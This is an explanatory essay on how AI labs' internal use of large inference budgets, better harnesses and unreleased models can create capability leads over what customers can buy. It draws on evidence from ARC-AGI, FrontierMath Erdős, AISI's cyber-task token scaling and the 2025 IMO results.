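# AI Labs' Internal Use of Large Inference Budgets and the Gap to Publicly Available Capability

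## How a lab's own use of AI can run ahead of what it sells

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models, sell access to them, and use them in-house to write software and do research. A lab can let a model work on one problem for days where a customer would wait minutes, run a thousand copies where a customer would run one, and use models it has never put on sale. If this gets results no customer can get, anyone who judges the state of AI by the products on the market will underestimate it. That matters to people who forecast AI progress and to governments, because their rules mostly take effect when a company releases something.

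Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and each token takes some computing to produce. The amount of computing used for a task can therefore vary after training has ended. This amount is the inference budget, and it can be measured in tokens, hours, dollars or separate attempts.

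There are several ways to use a larger inference budget. The model can reason for longer before it answers, checking and revising its work. It can work as an agent for hours, using surrounding software called a harness to repeatedly run programs, search the web, read the results and choose the next step. Or the user can start many agents on the same problem and keep the best result. The harness includes the agents' tools, stored notes and rules for starting and stopping attempts.

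In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared training a model to paying for someone's schooling, and using more inference to giving that person longer to do a job. An employee who has ten minutes to write a client report, with no second draft, will hand in something worse than the same employee with a thousand minutes.

In October 2025 Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer output. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. On a set of hard maths problems the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher, but only 6 points higher when the two models' outputs were the same length. The other 28 points came from letting the reasoning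 model write up to 30 times as much, which costs up to 30 times as much on every use. Longer output accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a second maths test. These exact shares should be treated with caution because they come from one pair of models from one company, and the link between the two models is assumed. According to Ord, a more general pattern is that each equal increase in score requires multiplying the number of tokens.

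### Model, budget and harness

A lab's lead over its customers can have three parts. The model gap comes from having a better model than any on sale, and the budget gap comes from using more inference on a task than customers do. The rest comes from a better harness.

It's easy to mistake a better harness for a bigger budget, because both can involve a lot of agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, held the model and the budget fixed and changed only the organisation. For each of 12 long tasks, from code for graphics chips to formal proofs, they had 100 agents running a fairly small model for 12 hours apiece. When the agents worked alone, they kept the best of the 100 results. When the agents worked in ten teams of ten, with a forum where teammates could post notes, they kept the best team's result, which on average was 27%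 higher. On one task, a formal proof, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8. (More collaboration isn't always better: a single team of 100 lost to ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they tried it.)

The three parts can't be separated cleanly. Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of a budget 30 times larger because it had been trained to, and a customer who used the same number of tokens with the older model would not have gained the same 28 points. So any estimate of how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from the budget depends on what one holds fixed while measuring.

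Labs also set up their models differently for internal use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and can connect internal systems to private code or let them launch training runs. Most of these differences are in the harness, but the lack of refusals is a small model gap, since customers can't buy the helpful-only version.

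Leads also differ in who knows about them. When a company announces a model but offers it only to selected outside organisations (restricted access), or publishes a score that took an enormous budget, the public knows the capability exists but can't buy it. In-house use tends to produce hidden leads, which outsiders don't know about. Kwon and Casper point out that a product on the market generates user reports, academic tests, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, whatever its maker chooses to disclose. A system used only in-house generates none of these. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, finds it unclear whether companies test their in-house systems the way they test the ones they release, though it calls its own account speculative for lack of outside insight.

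Some invented cases help to keep these apart:

1. A customer spends $1 million on a single hard problem through a lab's API, the interface through which outside developers send requests and pay per token.
2. A lab runs a model that is already on sale 1,000 times on one problem.
3. A lab runs an unreleased model once, on an ordinary budget.

A customer with $1 million has closed most of the budget gap, but still can't buy a model the lab doesn't sell or use the lab's private harness. The lab would probably spend less on the same job, because the customer pays the API price rather than what it costs the lab to produce the tokens.

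If a lab runs a public model 1,000 times with a public harness, its only advantage over outsiders is its budget. At $1,000 a run, a customer would pay $1 million for the same job, and anyone with that much money could repeat it and see the results. But if nobody outside the lab has done so, its lead stays hidden even though the model and harness are public.

The lab with the unreleased model has a model gap but no budget gap. Outsiders can't reproduce its run however much they spend, but they can extrapolate from older models or wait for the company to publish something. A lab that runs an unreleased model 1,000 times has both gaps.

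### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose a model solves a given problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a customer who tries once will nearly always conclude that it can't solve the problem, but a lab that tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.98^50). Getting to 99% takes 228 attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula against real attempts by a family of small models at 128 maths problems, and the chance of failure on each problem fell as fast as the formula predicts.

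The formula counts a success whenever any attempt is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage (whether any attempt is correct) from precision (whether the correct one can be picked out) and shows how much they can differ. On real software bugs, where a test suite can check each repair, one model of that year went from fixing 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The maths word problems had no such check. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best accuracy from choosing the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

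A check that works most of the time is better than none, but it limits how much a larger budget can help. Take p = 2% again, and suppose another 1% of attempts are wrong but pass the tests. One in three passing attempts is then wrong, so a user who accepts the first one has at most a 67% chance of a right answer, however many attempts the budget allows. With 50 attempts the chance is about 52%, compared with 64% if the tests caught every wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this effect on standard coding benchmarks. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, even with an unlimited budget. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

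More recent studies of agents differ on how well a method can pick a successful attempt from several. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the share of tasks with at least one success kept rising up to 16 parallel attempts, but no selection method, including asking GPT-5 to judge, chose a successful attempt as often as there was one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a small checking model trained on examples of agents' failures chose among an agent's attempts and reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On a software test the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. So checking improves with effort, and a lab that has built a good private checker gets more out of the same number of tokens than its customers do.

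Formal mathematics is the cleanest case because a computer checks every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. This checking let Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, set 68 open problems for AI systems without knowing the answers (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). It also makes the problems suitable for comparing the same model at a small and a large inference budget.

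The formula also works only if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason, and in practice they often do. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that one of Google's small models repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. Some problems also need an idea or knowledge that the model doesn't have, in which case p is zero and so is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

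This is hard to see from a single run. A model could have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set of 100. In another set of 100, it could have a 5% chance per attempt on each of 40 problems and be unable to solve the other 60 however many times it tried. With one attempt per problem, it would solve two on average in either set.

| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem has p = 2% | Solved if 60% have p = 0 and 40% have p = 5% |
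|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% |
| 50 | 64% | 37% |
| 200 | 98% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 40% |

The columns are nearly the same up to ten attempts but far apart by fifty, and past 200 the lab with the second set is wasting money. Real sets of problems usually fall in between, with a tail of problems whose p is tiny but positive. Schaeffer and colleagues showed mathematically that such a tail makes the average success rate over many problems rise far more slowly than the curve for any single problem, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are those with the smallest p.

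For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, its set of very hard maths problems with answers a program can check. One run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. Doubling from one run to two added 5.4 points, while doubling from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, so Epoch guessed that the total would level off just below 50%. It then ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems that no run had solved, and the model solved none of them.

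As Epoch itself noted, you can't tell from a hundred failed attempts whether a model's chance of success per attempt is zero or just very small. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. Hardly any customer would pay for 709 attempts at one maths problem. A lab might, if the problem mattered enough, so a larger budget could make the most difference on problems like this without anyone outside the lab noticing.

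Other factors also affected the FrontierMath scores. Giving GPT-5 ten times as many tokens per attempt raised its score from 25% to 29%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, which looks like an effect of the harness. The model matters too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, each solved six of 48 problems but together solved only eight, when about eleven would have been likely if successes were random. Epoch AI's later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the tier, including a problem that no model had solved before. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.4 had ten runs and GPT-5 Pro had two, but the results fit the table above. More attempts bring a lab closer to the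 most a model can solve, and a better model can raise that limit.

Many tasks yield a score instead of a pass or fail. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n attempts is μ plus σ times a factor that grows very slowly, from about 1.5 for ten attempts to 2.5 for a hundred. On one of the machine-learning tasks that Wang and colleagues set, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a σ of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should be about 82. A team of ten agents averaged 79.0 with a σ of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should be about 92. The teams' measured advantage was 17%, a bit larger than the 13% expected from these figures. Doubling an agent's working time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score by less than a point.

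The same formula explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, the frontier model in the comparison, gained little from reruns. It scored high and varied little from run to run. At equal dollar cost, several teams of the small model beat it on four of eight tasks. A lab therefore can't assume that its best model gains the most from a huge number of reruns. The gain is large when a model's results vary widely, or when it rarely succeeds and a checker can catch the rare success.

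### Inference for customers, inference for the next model

So far the extra inference has gone into getting an answer, but it can also go into making a better model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend on which of these the labs mainly do. GovAI, a think tank in London, published the paper in October 2025.

If the extra inference mostly serves customers, which Ord calls inference-at-deployment, its effects are large and fairly visible. Each use costs more. If every task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a new model spreads more slowly. The first systems that match a human at some job might cost more than the human. People with more money also get better answers; OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to its most inference-heavy version. The gap in inference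 budgets is then mostly between rich and poor users, and anyone willing to pay can see what a larger budget achieves.

In inference-during-training, a lab runs its current model at a large budget to produce better work than one quick pass would, then trains the next model on the results. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. A neural network suggested good moves for a position, and a search procedure ran that network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The search made play much stronger but took much more computation. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search chose together. It then added search to the improved network and repeated the process. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, against 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, about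 the level of a human professional.

That one network played at two levels more than 2,000 rating points apart, depending only on the computing spent per move, which is a budget gap. The loop also repeatedly turned this budget gap into a model gap, because play that needed heavy computing in one round needed little in the next. If a lab could do the same with language models, Ord writes, it might make its best model substantially more intelligent without anyone outside the company knowing. Policymakers would be unable to try the model or tell whether progress was speeding up.

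In the interview, Ord also worried about a simpler case, in which a company decides to use a million times the usual amount of inference on important internal work. By his rough figures, a model of GPT-4's generation trains on about ten trillion tokens and writes about a thousand per answer. A million times the usual answer is a billion tokens, which takes about one ten-thousandth of the computing used in the main training run, so someone adding up the company's total computing would see nothing unusual. Ord proposes requiring companies to report what their best systems can do now, including systems they haven't released, and what they plan for the near term.

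The October paper is a more cautious version of Forethought's February essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). In February, Ord used the word "derail" for the effect of inference-at-deployment on regulating models by their training compute. In October he says it complicates the practice, and adds that the thresholds need not be abandoned. He also now says that inference scaling makes stolen or openly published weights only "somewhat" less important. He dropped a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference was worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training, but kept a looser estimate that ten times the inference can do as much as 3 to 10 times the training compute, with gains that often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Both versions warn about unseen progress inside labs and call for disclosure.

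Ord also became more careful about the AlphaGo Zero loop. In the February essay he wrote of potentially explosive growth. In the revision he writes of more rapid growth and adds that nobody has yet seen a lab make the method work for language models, which "should give pause regarding its usefulness". That is some reason for doubt, but a weaker one than it would be for almost any other technique, because on Ord's own argument outsiders would not see it if a lab had made the method work on an unreleased model.

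## One model at two budgets: o3 on ARC-AGI and GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems

The cleanest way to measure a budget gap is to run one model at two spending levels and change nothing else. Outsiders seldom see a lab do this, but in December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI systems, test an early version of its o3 reasoning model at two spending levels.

### The o3 preview

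Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of ARC Prize's benchmarks, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, scored about 5%.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens and about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, so each doubling of compute added about 1.6 points on average. Time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, which suggests that OpenAI ran many of the samples in parallel. On 400 public puzzles, the larger budget raised the score from 82.8% to 91.5%. People find the roughly 9% of puzzles that the model still missed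 straightforward, and the model may have had almost no chance of solving them on any attempt.

Both runs used the same model, but OpenAI picked the two settings, and two points can't show where the gains would have stopped. OpenAI also didn't explain how it reduced 1,024 samples to one answer. François Chollet, the ARC Prize co-founder who wrote its analysis, guessed that o3 searched through many lines of reasoning while a second model judged them. If he was right, part of the gain was a harness effect that depended on a private judge. Chollet also thought that the model mattered more than the budget, since no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

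The cost of the runs is harder to determine, because ARC Prize has priced them three times. The programmer Simon Willison reported the first price at the time in a blog post, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. He wrote that the smaller setting cost $6,677 on the 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens, and that ARC Prize withheld the cost of the larger one. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI product, and Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reported a cost of around $200 a puzzle for the smaller setting. Since December 2025 ARC Prize has used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The table applies each price to the token counts for the 100 unpublished puzzles.

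| Price used | Per million tokens | Smaller setting, per puzzle | Larger setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

(One row of ARC Prize's own table still seems to use the March price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens on the public puzzles, which is about $600 per million.)

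The number of tokens stayed the same, so the tenfold difference in dollars comes entirely from the choice of price list. None of these dollar figures is what OpenAI paid to run the model. The ratio of 172 is a better measure of the budget gap than any dollar amount.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores as 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize that customers couldn't get the level of computing it had used for the preview. It had also tuned the released model for chat, and had trained only the preview directly on ARC puzzles. The high setting might have come closer to the preview's scores, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because answers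 to the easier puzzles had come back first.

So four months after seeing a score of 87.5%, customers could reliably get only 53%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that difference came from the budget, because the model, its training and the compute all changed at once. ARC Prize had published the scores and token counts on the day OpenAI announced the model, so the lead wasn't hidden.

These puzzles have since become much cheaper to solve. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is about a tenth of the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize paid people, and nearly 9,000 times cheaper than the current estimate for the o3 preview's larger setting. Some of the improvement may come from the benchmark's age, since its public puzzles have been online for years and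 newer models have probably trained on some of them. Even so, performance that required a huge budget in 2024 became cheap and routine in under two years. When a lab publishes an expensive result, it can be an early sign of what customers will soon get for cents.

### GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a test of 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website that tracks the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked conjectures that were still open in August. He judged that a person who settled any of them could publish the result in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

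Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which became OpenAI's flagship model that month, solved two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All five had the same budget and harness, so Astra's advantage is a model gap. But the gap is only two conjectures, and nobody has checked whether the other four models would solve any with a larger budget.

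The official run accidentally tested a second budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded one solution that had cost $405.

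That solution disproved the conjecture in Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom call it probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem. The problem concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that, for any such fraction, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n. Under the $300 limit, Astra's result on this problem counts as a failure.

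Their correction is imperfect because the tool that showed Astra its remaining budget also used the wrong prices. It showed about $140 left when Astra had already spent $300, and an agent that knew its true budget might have worked differently. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, notes more generally that spending curves depend on what the agent expects, since someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day.

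Adamczewski and Bloom then retried the same problems with larger budgets and modified versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. They put the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000, which seems to count each failure at its intended $300. At their own corrected prices, the run cost closer to $36,000.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of the solutions |
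|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The results don't show that spending several times as much took Astra from two solutions to five, because the extra attempts changed the money per attempt, the number of attempts and the harness at once. Epoch tried some problems more often than others, and infrastructure failures ended some attempts. One mathematician selected the problems, and seven of them concern the same kind of number set, so one new idea could in principle settle several. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the extra attempts shouldn't be read as a benchmark score.

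Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repeating them produced only different arguments. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, and the official limit would have cut all of them off. A limit of about $620 would have allowed at least one solution to each. On this evidence, longer attempts helped Astra more than repeated short ones, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck.

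Most of the money went on failed attempts. The 14 successful attempts in the table cost less than $4,600 together, about 2% of the total. Astra made 172 full attempts at another 56 problems, between two and five on each, and solved none of them. A lab that can afford 200 attempts doesn't need to know beforehand which problems Astra will solve, but a customer who wants one particular conjecture settled has no way of knowing whether it is among them.

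The 172 failures also don't prove that those problems were out of reach, since they amount to only about three attempts per problem. The budget also has to cover writing the proof in Lean. If a proof relies on a standard result that Lean's library lacks, the model has to prove that result first, which can use more of the budget than finding the argument did.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the set, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. OpenAI produced them with a model it hadn't released, so they don't show what a bigger budget would have done for Astra. But they showed within weeks that Astra's 3% in September was not the limit of what AI could do on these problems.

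### A better harness can look like a bigger budget

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses, so the gap between them is not another budget effect. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer built for long conversations. For Astra, these keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense old messages.

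| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

A bigger budget doesn't explain the jump from 62.7% to 99.9%, because the higher score cost about $7,000 less. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The effort setting is also an unreliable measure of spending. In the Standard harness, each step up from medium raised the score and lowered the cost, presumably because an agent that thinks more before each move wastes fewer moves.

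OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out the game again each turn and lost track of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same.

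OpenAI didn't keep this advantage for itself, since customers can switch on the same two settings through its API. But people who judged the model by a generic harness underestimated it. ARC Prize has good reason to keep such a harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now reports both scores. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, describes how widely people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this too. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gap between the models.

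Outsiders may be able to build such a harness for other models too. The Strands Agents project, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% for the same model on the official harness. Because the claim is about the project's own software, it needs independent checking.

### Raising the token limit with the model held fixed

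The most systematic evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested models on hacking exercises with much larger budgets than evaluators normally use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

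AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60, which any customer could afford. So tests with a tight limit can miss abilities that are already available to customers, as well as ones that only a lab could pay for.

AISI later estimated how the token limit affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is shaky because it probably extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted. In May, AISI gave the longest task in its suite as 12 hours.

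The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who extends the trend at the lower limit would therefore expect long tasks to become possible later than one who extends the trend at the higher limit.

A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves short ones unaffected, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task and found that its token use rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that would take a person an hour took an agent millions of tokens, and tasks that would take a week took billions. No model that AISI tested could finish *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20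 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens.

The effect of larger budgets varies a lot by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper led by AISI staff, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with budgets well above the usual ones. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points on average when the limit went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by 11.9 points. Gains were only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, hardly changed.

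The gains on the software tests were small, but evaluators were already allowing up to 7 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so the starting budgets already captured most of the benefit. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two tests by about 25%. The large gains are also hard to interpret. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the spread in gains between models was almost as large as the average gain. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a success if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. This scoring measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, even if it can't tell which one is correct, so a customer without an answer key would do worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain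 was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without.

They also found that on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept gaining as the budget grew. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks, and solving them more consistently, rather than by using fewer tokens. If that pattern holds, a lab's lead in budget and its lead in models reinforce each other, because its newest model gains the most from a huge budget.

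*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. The paper is right about diminishing returns, but its chart averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so different points on the line represent different models. The tests that hold the model fixed are better evidence, and they show newer models levelling off later or not at all within the budgets tested.

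### What evaluators can afford

Most evaluators set limits because they have to pay for every run. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. Epoch built MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, partly to avoid such low limits. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a smaller program in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch estimates the same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Epoch's regular leaderboard still stops each attempt after seven days, so the 19-day run would have exceeded that limit.

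ARC Prize also has a limit. According to its notes, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize published Astra's results anyway, at $17,000 to $50,000 a run. The o3 preview's larger setting exceeded the same limit in 2024, and ARC Prize reported its result separately from the score that counted.

METR tries to set token and time limits high enough that they don't affect a model's score. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs each model six times per task within those limits, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This works if scores level off at some affordable budget. METR acknowledges that the plateau score isn't well defined if scores never level off, and METR researcher joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the limits of token scaling are currently unclear to METR.

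Some limits are deliberate, because a test can't distinguish between models that all solve nearly everything, and a tight budget restores the differences. AISI found that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its hacking tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon. By May, the newest models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks even with the cap. At that point, no choice of budget could make the suite informative, and it needed harder tasks.

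An evaluator with a fixed limit can therefore miss a solution that costs slightly more than the limit, as happened with Erdős problem 1. It can also miss whole classes of long tasks, underestimate how quickly models are improving, and mistake a poor harness for a weak model. Epoch could test Astra before release only because it had access to the model, and METR's published horizons cover only public models. None of these figures include unreleased models that outsiders can't access, whatever the budget.

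Larger limits would solve part of this, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against computing instead of a single number. But if success rises by the same amount with each doubling of computing, the last of those gains takes as much computing as everything before it. AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from smaller runs. Until those methods work, results at large budgets will mostly come from whoever can pay for the runs, and for the largest budgets that is usually the lab that made the model.

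## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad systems and the versions sold afterwards

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their AI systems had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading maths contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and examiners mark the whole written proof. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), 67 of the 630 contestants won gold that year. Both AI systems solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42.

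No customer could buy either system. But Google soon began selling a faster version of its system and later published scores for both versions on the same test. Those scores make it possible to measure how many months one capability took to go from a private run to a product.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's researchers announced its result on 19 July in posts that Willison (2025) quoted at length in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The system was an experimental reasoning model that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for the Olympiad. It worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI hadn't entered the competition, so it recruited three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The researchers partly credited "test-time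 compute scaling", meaning a larger inference budget. One of them, Noam Brown, wrote that the model thinks for hours, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning model thought for seconds. The experimental model gave no answer to the sixth problem, according to the fuller text of the posts in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

Google announced its result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The announcement describes the system as a version of Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini model that explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. The system worked in ordinary language and finished within the time limit. To reach silver a year earlier, Google's systems had needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems into a formal language. Google said more than OpenAI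 about how it had prepared the model. It had trained the model further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions to maths problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students'.

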